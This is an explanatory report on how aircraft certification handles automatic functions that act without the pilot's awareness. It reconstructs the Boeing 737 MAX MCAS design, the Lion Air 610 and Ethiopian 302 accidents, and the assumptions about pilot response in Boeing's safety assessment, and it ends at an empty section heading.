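# Certifying autonomous functions that act without the operator's awareness

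## Automatic functions the operator does not see, and how aircraft are certified

Aircraft, and increasingly road vehicles, have automatic functions that move the controls without a command from the operator or any notification. Most of these functions work for decades without trouble, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes drew attention to what can happen when one does not. The aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Engineers who certify such a function have to judge what happens when it goes wrong, and their judgement often depends on an assumption about how the pilot will respond. A pilot who does not know that the function exists,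 or cannot see it working, is poorly prepared to respond as they assume.

A *background function* is an automatic function that acts on the vehicle without an operator's command and without making its action plain to the operator. An autopilot holding a selected altitude is not a background function, since the pilot switched it on and the cockpit displays its mode, although some of the adjustments it makes may fit the definition. Background functions differ in *authority*, which is how far, how fast and how often they may move a control. A function that can drive the stabilizer to its stop may be as hard for the pilot to notice as one that can shift the rudder by a few degrees.

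### Four kinds of hiddenness

The operator may not know that the function exists, because nobody mentioned it in training and no switch or display is labeled with its name. An operator who does know about it may still be unable to tell when it is acting. Its inputs may also be hidden, as when a pilot sees thrust fall but cannot tell which sensor reading caused the change. Or the function may have failed without any sign. Existence, activity, inputs and failure can each be hidden while the other three are visible, and the danger depends a good deal on which one is hidden.

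The yaw damper, standard on jet airliners, is a harmless example of hidden automatic activity. Swept-wing aircraft tend to swing from side to side while rolling, and the damper senses the swing and repeatedly moves the rudder slightly to stop it. Pilots do not notice the individual corrections and do not need to, because they know the damper is there, it can move the rudder only a little, and the cockpit normally shows a light or message if it fails. Automatic trim can also go unnoticed, but its safety margin is smaller. It repositions the stabilizer so that the elevator, the smaller moving surface behind it, does not have to hold a steady load. On some aircraft a wheel turns beside the pilot's knee as this happens, and on others almost nothing in the cockpit moves. The stabilizer is powerful, so a pilot who takes over from an autopilot that has trimmed a long way can meet unexpected forces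 on the controls.

Designers have good reasons to want functions that work without the pilot's involvement. A damper corrects faster and more often than a person could, and if the cockpit reported every correction, the few important messages would be hard to notice. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on safety assessment, also allows designers to suppress alerts in phases such as takeoff, when the crew's reaction to an alert could be more dangerous than not knowing about the problem.

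Manufacturers disagree about how much a pilot should see. Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, a review of cockpit automation, describes Airbus cockpits as offering more automatic functions and less feedback, in the hope of reducing workload. Airbus sidesticks and thrust levers stay still while the automatic systems fly, whereas the controls on Boeing aircraft move. Both makers have very low accident rates, and Xu considers the accident data too thin to settle which philosophy is better. Xu also cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies, in which higher levels of automation were associated with better performance and lower workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and weaker manual skills.

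### Applicants, authorities and type certificates

A company that wants to sell a new airliner needs a *type certificate*, the approval of its design, from a certifying authority such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company is called the *applicant*, a term that also covers firms seeking approval to modify someone else's aircraft. According to the Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the applicant must show that the product complies with the relevant regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. For a new aircraft this typically takes five to eight years, and the FAA delegates part of the work to the manufacturer's own staff, who act on its behalf.

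*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how certification begins. The authority, in consultation with the applicant, establishes the *certification basis*, which consists of the applicable regulations and any special conditions for unusual features. The applicant then proposes a *means of compliance*, a plan for satisfying that basis. Authorities approve flight software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. A background function therefore has no certificate of its own, and the authority learns about it through the documents for the systems that contain it.

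An *amended* type certificate covers a changed version of an already approved design. The FAA issued the original certificate for the 737 in 1967 and, by the Special Committee's count, has amended it 13 times for successive models. It approved the MAX this way in March 2017. When amending a certificate, the FAA concentrates on the changes and the areas they affect. The rule for changed products allows some parts of the aircraft to meet older standards than a new design would have to meet.

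### From hazard assessment to safety assessment

Section 25.1309 of the US regulations is the central requirement on systems in large aircraft. The FAA rewrote it in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September that year. European requirements are very similar. The rule is binding, whereas the FAA's guidance describes one acceptable way to meet it.

The applicant starts with a *functional hazard assessment*, which lists what each function does, how it could go wrong, and how severe the consequences would be. For a yaw damper, the list would include the damper ceasing to work, moving the rudder when it should not, and driving the rudder to the limit of its authority and staying there. Each entry is a *failure condition*, meaning the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in it. At this stage the engineers consider the function, not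 the details of its wiring and code. Rushby points out that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. This is quite relevant to background functions, because an aircraft may fly well without one but be in trouble if the function acts at the wrong time.

The FAA's guidance defines five grades of failure severity and ties each to a permitted probability. These probabilities are averages per flight hour, and the guidance treats them as orders of magnitude.

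| Grade | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on flight crew | Permitted likelihood | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
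| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | So much work or distress that the crew may not perform its tasks accurately or completely | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The hazard grade determines nearly all of the later assessment. A minor condition usually needs only a review of the design and its installation, while a hazardous or catastrophic one needs a detailed, usually quantitative, analysis. Engineers may work upwards from each component, asking what its failure would do, or downwards through a *fault tree*, which starts from the feared outcome and traces the combinations of failures that could produce it. The result is the *system safety assessment*, which shows whether the finished design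 meets the targets set by the hazard grades. These steps do not correct a mistaken grade, so even a faultless analysis can test the design against the wrong target. The grade may also depend on the assumption that the pilot will correct the failure in time.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ was derived less scientifically than its precision suggests. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all system causes combined. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

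Rushby derives the same number another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic conditions apiece, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition gives about one event in the life of the fleet. Production runs now reach the thousands. With the same use, 5,000 aircraft would fly about 5 × 10⁸ hours, and about fifty events would be expected if all hundred conditions occurred at exactly the limiting rate. The FAA defends the old figure on practical grounds, saying that the safety achieved in service remains acceptable when designers combine the numbers with fail-safe design. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

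### Single failures and hidden failures

Fail-safe design assumes that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic failure condition, no matter how improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA accepts that some failures are so physically implausible that any knowledgeable person would rule them out, but an applicant may not use probability to make that case. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when the FAA approved the 737 MAX, already told designers to assume single failures regardless of their probability.

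Several failures count as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The FAA's examples of common causes include a sensor that supplies data to more than one system. Two computers reading the same faulty sensor do not protect against that fault. But the prohibition in section 25.1309 applies only to catastrophic conditions. If the hazard assessment grades a function's misbehaviour as major, the section allows a single faulty sensor to cause it, provided the event is remote enough.

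The FAA calls a failure *latent* if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. Such a failure may do no harm by itself but remove a layer of protection against the next failure. The risk depends on how long the first failure stays hidden. Suppose a backup is broken and undetected for one thousandth of the time, and the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The combination then occurs at about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the target for catastrophic failures. If the main system fails ten times as often, the backup can be broken and undetected for only one ten-thousandth of the time. Since 2024, applicants have had to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize their duration. The FAA acknowledged that its previous regulations did not prevent certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one more could cause a catastrophe.

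The rules are uneven on what the crew must learn in flight. Section 25.1309 requires the aircraft to give the crew information about unsafe system operating conditions in time for corrective action. The FAA accepts aircraft behaviour that makes the condition apparent, such as buffeting before a stall, in place of a light or a message. Another section requires an alert when the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes or degrades normal handling. Both provisions cover failures and, to some extent, a function's activity, but neither requires the crew to know about a function that is working as designed, or which sensors it reads.

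### Development assurance

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break. They are of little use for design mistakes, which software repeats every time the triggering circumstances arise. Testing cannot find every mistake in a complex system either, because engineers cannot list all the states it might enter. The aviation industry therefore relies on *development assurance*, which is planned work on requirements, design and checking, intended to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The more severe the possible consequences, the more rigorous this work must be.

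*DesCert* (2022), a report on software certification methods, lists five levels of rigour based on the severity of a failure's effects: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The applicant proposes a level for each function, and for the hardware or software items that carry it out, and must justify the choice in its certification plan. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) states that the authority must agree to the plan. It also recognises an industry standard for the process, ARP4754A, which SAE International revised as *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).

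Software has its own standard, DO-178C, which sets objectives for areas such as requirements, testing and change control. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Level E has none. The largest drop is from Level C (major) to Level D (minor). The totals understate the differences among the higher levels because they don't show how many objectives require a check by someone independent of the development team.

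The hazard grades set permitted rates of failure, while the assurance levels set how much evidence is needed that the software is correct. Rushby points out that it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness amounts to a lower rate of failure. Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood propose considering the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. More checking can reasonably raise that probability. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness because it requires software to do what its written requirements should have specified, not just what they do specify. Rushby traces most software errors to requirements that were wrong.

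Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reached a compatible result by a different method. Working at NASA, they reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, level by level, and found that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements given to the software team. Programmers can therefore satisfy every objective for a background function, make no errors, and still deliver one that does something dangerous.

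### Compliance and safety

This gap between the written requirement and the right one also exists for whole aircraft. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that as systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, regulations become less likely to cover every scenario, so complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety". The panel wanted designers to remove hazards through design and depend less on pilots.

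According to Rushby, an aircraft can comply with a standard and still be unsafe because nobody has to check whether the standard's reasoning holds for that design. A standard rests on an argument that certain evidence is enough to show safety, but the committees that write standards seldom record the argument. The applicant only has to produce the evidence. The main alternative is a *safety case*, in which the applicant sets out its claims, evidence and reasoning for the specific system. A safety case does not guarantee good reasoning either. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

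The existing approach also has a strong record. The Special Committee, which judged the FAA's process effective while recommending changes, reported that US airline deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. It credited technology, training, procedures and oversight together, so the figures do not measure certification's contribution alone. They also mostly reflect familiar systems rather than new background functions with unusual authority, for which assumptions inherited from older designs are least likely to hold.

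### The manuals and who approves them

Pilots learn much of what they know about a function from three kinds of manual. The *flight manual* contains the aircraft's limitations, performance data and procedures, including those that crews must have for responding to failures. The FAA approves it along with the design.

Pilots use the *crew operating manual* day to day. It describes the aircraft's systems and gives fuller procedures than the flight manual. The manufacturer writes it, and in the United States the FAA approves the flight manual but not the manufacturer's version of this manual. Each airline adapts it into its own manual, which FAA inspectors approve or accept as part of overseeing the airline. The manufacturer's *training manual* explains flying technique and how to handle failures, and it is not part of the design approval either. The FAA instead approves the airline's training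 programme, and a board of FAA pilots sets the minimum training for each aircraft type.

Safety assessment is linked to these books mainly through pilot action. The FAA asks applicants to make sure the flight manual contains every crew action they have used to justify a hazard grade. If the assessment relies on no pilot action, or on a general procedure already in the manual, the applicant can meet this requirement without naming the function.

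## How MCAS worked and what it did in the two accident flights

Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the crew operating manual, so the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia, could not have looked it up. Investigators later used the flight recorders to work out what MCAS had done on that flight, on the same aircraft's flight the day before, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

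### Why Boeing added it

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher to make them fit. At a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine casings produce lift. They sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so this lift pushes the nose up. Without MCAS, a pilot pulling towards a stall would have felt the control column grow lighter, but US regulations require the pull to keep increasing.

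MCAS made up the missing force by moving the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose. Accounts differ on how serious the underlying problem was. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the larger engines as causing aerodynamic instability in critical situations. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, says more mildly that MCAS gives a desirable increase in control force and reduces a tendency to pitch up.

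### From high-speed turns to low-speed flight

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots almost never fly, such as the steadily tightening turns test pilots use to explore the approach to a stall. A small stabilizer movement has a large effect at high speed, so this version could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor (the g-force felt in a tight turn) were high, so a false angle-of-attack reading could not have set it off in an ordinary climb.

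Test flights in 2016 showed that handling near a stall was also unsatisfactory at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the earlier figure. An aircraft can also approach a low-speed stall without any unusual g-force, so Boeing dropped the load-factor condition, which meant the stronger version could activate with one fewer condition met.

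Recorder data from the Ethiopian flight match the larger figure. MCAS's first command moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is full nose-down.

### The version in service

MCAS was software in the aircraft's two flight control computers. It was part of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s also had and which makes small stabilizer adjustments when a pilot is flying by hand. Only one computer could command these adjustments at a time. The left one was active on the first flight after power-up, and the two then normally alternated from flight to flight. Each computer used the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side, so a faulty left sensor could trigger MCAS only on flights when the left computer was active.

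According to KNKT and to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian investigators' final report, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). The angle of attack and Mach number also determined how far MCAS moved the stabilizer. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. This was the automatic trim rate for flight with the flaps extended, three times the usual automatic rate with them retracted. With the flaps up, the pilots' electric trim moved the stabilizer at about 0.2 degrees per second, so they took longer to undo a command than MCAS had taken to make it.

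If the angle of attack fell below a reset threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to roughly where it had started, but this never happened with a sensor stuck on a high reading. The pilots could stop or reverse a command at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels, but this also reset the function, and MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they trimmed only part of the way, the next command started from a worse position. The FAA's summary of the review that returned the aircraft to service (FAA, 2020) explains that each command added an increment regardless of where the stabilizer already was. Several in a row could therefore push the stabilizer beyond what the pilots could counter with the elevator alone. From 4.6 units, two full commands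 with no correction would reach the nose-down stop.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, although on a 737 it normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could stop MCAS and keep it off by moving either of two *cutout switches* behind the thrust levers, which cut power to the trim motor. This also disabled the electric trim switches on the control wheels, so the pilots then had to turn the trim wheel by hand, about fifteen turns for each degree of stabilizer movement.

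### The flight before Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months into service when its left-side air data began to fail. From 26 October 2018 the captain's display intermittently showed warning flags in place of airspeed and altitude. The cause was probably a broken circuit in the left angle-of-attack sensor, which later tests showed worked only when warm. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor with a second-hand unit that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft's computers had withheld the old sensor's data as invalid, but they did not detect the replacement's error and used its readings.

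A test after installation should have caught the error. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended test equipment, so he used an approved alternative, but he did not record the readings. KNKT could not establish that he had done the test properly. He gave the investigators photographs as evidence, but some showed a time before the replacement sensor had arrived and others showed a different aircraft.

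That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight. The two pilots' altitude readings differed by an average of 1,000 feet. After the flaps came up and the autopilot disengaged, the nose-down commands began, and the crew repeatedly trimmed against them. At about 10,000 feet they used the cutout switches and the movement stopped. At about 17,000 feet they restored the electric trim, the commands returned, and they switched it off again. They trimmed with the wheel for the rest of the flight.

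They had treated the problem as a *runaway stabilizer*, a fault that pilots have a standard checklist for, and did not need to know what was driving the motor. They also had advantages over the next crew. FlightGlobal reports that they knew about the replaced sensor, which KNKT thought "may have helped", and a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. KNKT called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running "highly unusual".

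The crew reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements to maintenance, along with a warning light for the elevator feel system, which adjusts the forces on the control column. They left out the most important facts, which were that the stick shaker had activated and that they had used the runaway stabilizer checklist. The engineers in Jakarta flushed the left-side pressure-sensing lines, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the systems passed, and released the aircraft at 02:30 the next morning.

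### Lion Air 610

The first officer called for the captain to raise the nose at 06:20:33 local time. Two seconds later the captain's stick shaker started, though the aircraft was not close to a stall. The false angle-of-attack reading that triggered it also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude, because the computers use that angle to correct their pressure measurements. Within forty seconds the first officer had called out a takeoff configuration warning, a disarmed automatic brake, and disagreements in airspeed and altitude. When he asked the air traffic controller how high they were, the controller said 900 feet, while the pilots' displays showed 790 and 1,040.

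An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have indicated that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this message, but a software error made it work only with an optional display. About one airline in five had chosen the display, but Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had not.

MCAS first acted at 06:22:33, when the flaps finished retracting. In ten seconds it moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, and for the next two and a half minutes the automatic trim movements were slower and mostly brief. At 06:24:52 the flaps began to retract again. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this, so the crew may never have connected the flaps with the trim movements.

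MCAS resumed at 06:25:27 and acted 21 times over the next five minutes. The captain trimmed against it each time. In total, MCAS ran the trim motor for a little over a minute and a half, and the captain ran it the other way for about two minutes. This kept the stabilizer mostly between 5 and 6 units, and the altitude varied around 5,000 feet.

Meanwhile, the first officer was working on a different problem, unreliable airspeed. The captain had asked for that checklist, which fitted the alerts, and the first officer took about a minute to find it and start reading it aloud. The controller, who knew that the flight had a control problem, gave six heading changes in under four minutes, and the first officer had to answer each one. At 06:28 the captain sent for an airline engineer travelling in the cabin and asked him to look at what was happening.

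At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. The next MCAS command came twelve seconds later and ran for eight seconds, moving the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer trimmed back for one second. He continued to use short inputs, which totaled about ten seconds, while the MCAS commands totaled 23 seconds. The stabilizer went to 2.9 units, then 1.3, then 0.3, and his pull on the column rose from 65 to 93 pounds. The captain was on the radio, telling the controller that he could not determine their altitude and asking for other traffic to stay clear. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was OK. The recording ended at 06:31:54. MCAS had acted 26 times since the second flap retraction.

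### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Four months earlier, the FAA had issued an emergency directive instructing crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure if they encountered the Lion Air failure. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total.

The left angle-of-attack sensor read normally on the runway. Its reading began to go wrong at 08:38:44 local time, seconds after liftoff, and soon jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor read about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, his airspeed and altitude readings became wrong, and a caution light came on for the anti-ice system, which heats the sensor. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, at 08:39:23. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot was using the same false data. It lowered the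 nose to reach a miscalculated minimum safe speed, and disconnected after 32 seconds. The flaps began retracting at 08:39:45 and were fully up at 08:40:00, which met the last condition for MCAS to activate.

| Local time | MCAS command | Stabilizer position (units) | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:40:00 | 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 | Captain pulled with about 90 pounds, then trimmed up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
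| 08:40:22 | 7 seconds | 2.3 to roughly 0.4, judging by the trim rate | Captain trimmed up for 9 seconds, back to 2.3; crew then used the cutout switches |
| 08:40:43 | Command sent, motor unpowered | 2.3, no movement | Both pilots pulled on the columns |
| 08:43:21 | 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 | Both pilots pulled; no further electric trim |

The first officer suggested using the cutout switches at 08:40:35, and the crew had used them by about 08:40:38, less than forty seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches stopped the stabilizer's movement but left it at 2.3 units, more than two degrees short of where it had been before the first command. The pilots had to hold the nose up with an average combined pull of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

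The aircraft's speed made their position worse. The engines had stayed close to takeoff thrust, and at 08:41:21 the overspeed warning sounded as the aircraft passed 340 knots. The autothrottle did not reduce thrust for the climb as it normally would, because the flight management computer had detected the conflict between the left and right airspeeds and stopped sending it valid commands. The pilots got no alert about this, only a small mode display that still showed "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The captain called out the speed, but neither pilot reduced the thrust.

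At 08:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not, tried the manual wheel, and reported within about seven seconds that this did not work either. The wheel had not failed, but air loads on the stabilizer can make it too stiff for one person to turn at high speed when the pilots are holding the elevator up against a nose-down stabilizer. Returning the stabilizer to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel.

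The crew asked to return to the airport. At about 08:43:08 the captain said "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches going back on. The crew tried unsuccessfully to engage the autopilot again and made two short electric trim inputs that did not move the stabilizer. Holding the trim switches would have moved it, since the motor had power again and pilot trim always overrode MCAS. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated for the last time. The nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to nearly 8 degrees below it in three and a half seconds. When the recorders stopped, at about 08:43:44, the aircraft was diving at more than 40 degrees and about 500 knots.

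### The dispute over causes

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, including Boeing's design and assumptions, the sensor's calibration, the maintenance records and the crew. The ninth factor, as reproduced by the air accident archive BAAA, was that the crew could not effectively manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls. KNKT attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in training. Both pilots' training records contain remarks about such weaknesses going back several years.

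The Ethiopian investigators gave a narrower answer. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces their probable cause, which was repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack signal. They described the activation as unrecoverable. Two foreign agencies that had taken part in the investigation objected publicly: the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which represented the country where the aircraft was designed and built, and the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), which had extracted the flight recorder data.

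NTSB (2022) published its comments itself after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but rejected the word "unrecoverable", arguing that a crew following the procedures of the time could have regained control. In objections whose publication Key.Aero also reported, the BEA criticised the crew for not following the stall or unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first acted, and the captain for persisting with the autopilot while the stick shaker was running. It also said that the crew used too little electric trim and failed to reduce thrust, which together made the column and the trim wheel too heavy to move.

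The agencies also disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The Ethiopian report lists electrical and flight control faults in the months before the accident and argues that a bird strike could not explain them. In further comments, NTSB (2023) disputed this and several other findings, and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

The recorder data support the NTSB's view that the aircraft could have been recovered. MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used electric trim, and about twelve more seconds of electric trim before the pilots used the cutout switches would have brought the stabilizer back to 4.6 units. The FAA's directive mentioned trimming before using the switches but did not require it.

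Crew performance is harder to accept as a separate cause of comparable weight. Three crews met this fault and two lost their aircraft, including one that had been told about the failure and used the prescribed switches within forty seconds. The high thrust resulted partly from the same false reading, and the stick shaker and false airspeeds directed both crews towards procedures that did not mention the stabilizer. Maintenance matters more in the Indonesian case, where a proper installation test or a fuller log entry could have kept the aircraft on the ground. It does not explain the Ethiopian accident if the NTSB is right that a bird damaged the sensor, which was working normally until after takeoff.

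## How safety assessments count on the pilot's response

Years before either accident, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not. Its engineers rated the failure major, two steps below catastrophic, because they expected the pilots to notice the movement and stop it. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the crews of the three flights responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

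### How credit for pilot action lowers a grade

*Credit for pilot action* means grading a failure as less severe because the engineers assume that the pilot will correct it in time. The engineers first work out what the failure would do if nobody intervened. A stabilizer that keeps moving nose-down will eventually put an airliner into a dive that its pilots cannot stop, so an uncorrected runaway is catastrophic. The engineers then ask what the crew would notice, what they would have to do, and how long they would have. If the answers are satisfactory, the engineers grade only the effects that remain after the correction. These might be a few hundred feet of lost altitude and some extra work for the crew, which would count as a major condition, or even a minor one.

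The FAA's current guidance sets conditions for counting on the crew's response in a safety assessment. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with the crew's other safety tasks. The applicant should verify that the aircraft gives the indications the crew would rely on, that crews will recognize them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make these judgements, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The FAA adds that applicants should not substitute crew action for appropriate system design.

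The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the crew can recognize the failure and the workload is not excessive, the applicant gets full credit for the crew's response. The analysis may then assume that the crew corrects the failure, which in effect sets the pilot's chance of failing to zero.

The grade then determines how much protection the designer has to build. Grading unwanted stabilizer movement as major instead of catastrophic raises the permitted probability ten thousandfold, lowers the development assurance level from A to C, and removes the rule that no single failure may cause it, so one sensor may be enough. For major conditions, the FAA's guidance allows even complex systems without redundancy, sometimes on a qualitative analysis alone. For a system that closely resembles one already in service, a design review and a satisfactory service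 record are usually enough.

The hazardous grade, between the two, does not explicitly forbid single failures, but its limit of 10⁻⁷ is hard to meet with one sensor. Satcom Guru, a specialist aviation blog, argues that this grade would have forced Boeing to give MCAS two sensors and two hardware paths. The safety assessment relied on the pilot's response instead of a second sensor.

### The assumptions behind the MCAS grade

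Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, which it uses for flight control hazards on all its models:

1. Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded input and can counteract it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
2. Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce any increased control force, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
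4. Pilots follow the procedures they have memorized in training.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The first two resemble a regulation on stability augmentation systems, which requires that pilots be able to counteract a failure initially without exceptional skill or strength. The third comes almost word for word from a passage in the FAA's flight test guide about the forces a pilot must hold on the controls. The guide treats the high forces after a failure as lasting no significant time because it assumes that the pilot will retrim at once. That assumption is a convention for judging control forces in flight tests, but Boeing used it in the MCAS assessment to predict what an airline crew would do.

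The third assumption mattered most, because a false sensor reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one, since the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. The 2.5-degree limit on MCAS therefore held across repeated activations only if the pilots fully undid every command. The panel found that the crews' actions in the two accidents were not consistent with this assumption.

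In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing gave three reasons for grading the hazard as major. Pilots would readily notice the unwanted trim from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. And they would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. But the column alone could counter only a single MCAS command, not several in succession, and MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts rather than continuously.

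Boeing also assumed that experienced 737 NG pilots would fly the MAX. The panel found that Boeing had relied on this assumption when it cited the MAX's similarity to the NG to justify some exceptions from newer regulations. But some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and some pilots, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines 302, were new pilots when they started flying it.

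### Four seconds to respond

Under FAA flight test guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a simulated malfunction, usually allowing one second for a pilot to recognize it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to have turned this test instruction into a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. If pilots always did so, the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees at the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second before they stepped in. That is less than half of a full 2.5-degree command, and the pilot was supposed to overcome it without difficulty.

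The panel found no studies to support the one-second and three-second figures. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. An applicant has to justify a recognition time only if it is shorter than one second. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, who expects none. Studies of pilots and accidents have found considerably longer times. The captain of Ethiopian Airlines 302 first used the trim switches about twelve seconds after MCAS began its first command.

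Boeing used a similar allowance to show that the aircraft handled acceptably when out of trim. It tested the aircraft with the stabilizer 0.6 degrees too far nose-down, the distance ordinary electric trim moves it in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would have moved about 0.8 degrees in three seconds, and a complete MCAS command moved it more than four times the tested amount. A late response therefore leaves the crew with a larger error to correct and, if they have cut the electric power, a trim wheel that is harder to turn.

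Boeing had evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to uncommanded MCAS activation, and found the result catastrophic. One test can't establish how often airline pilots would be that slow, but it showed that a few seconds of delay could make the difference between a major failure and a catastrophic one, even with the early, 0.6-degree version of MCAS.

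### What the simulator tests left out

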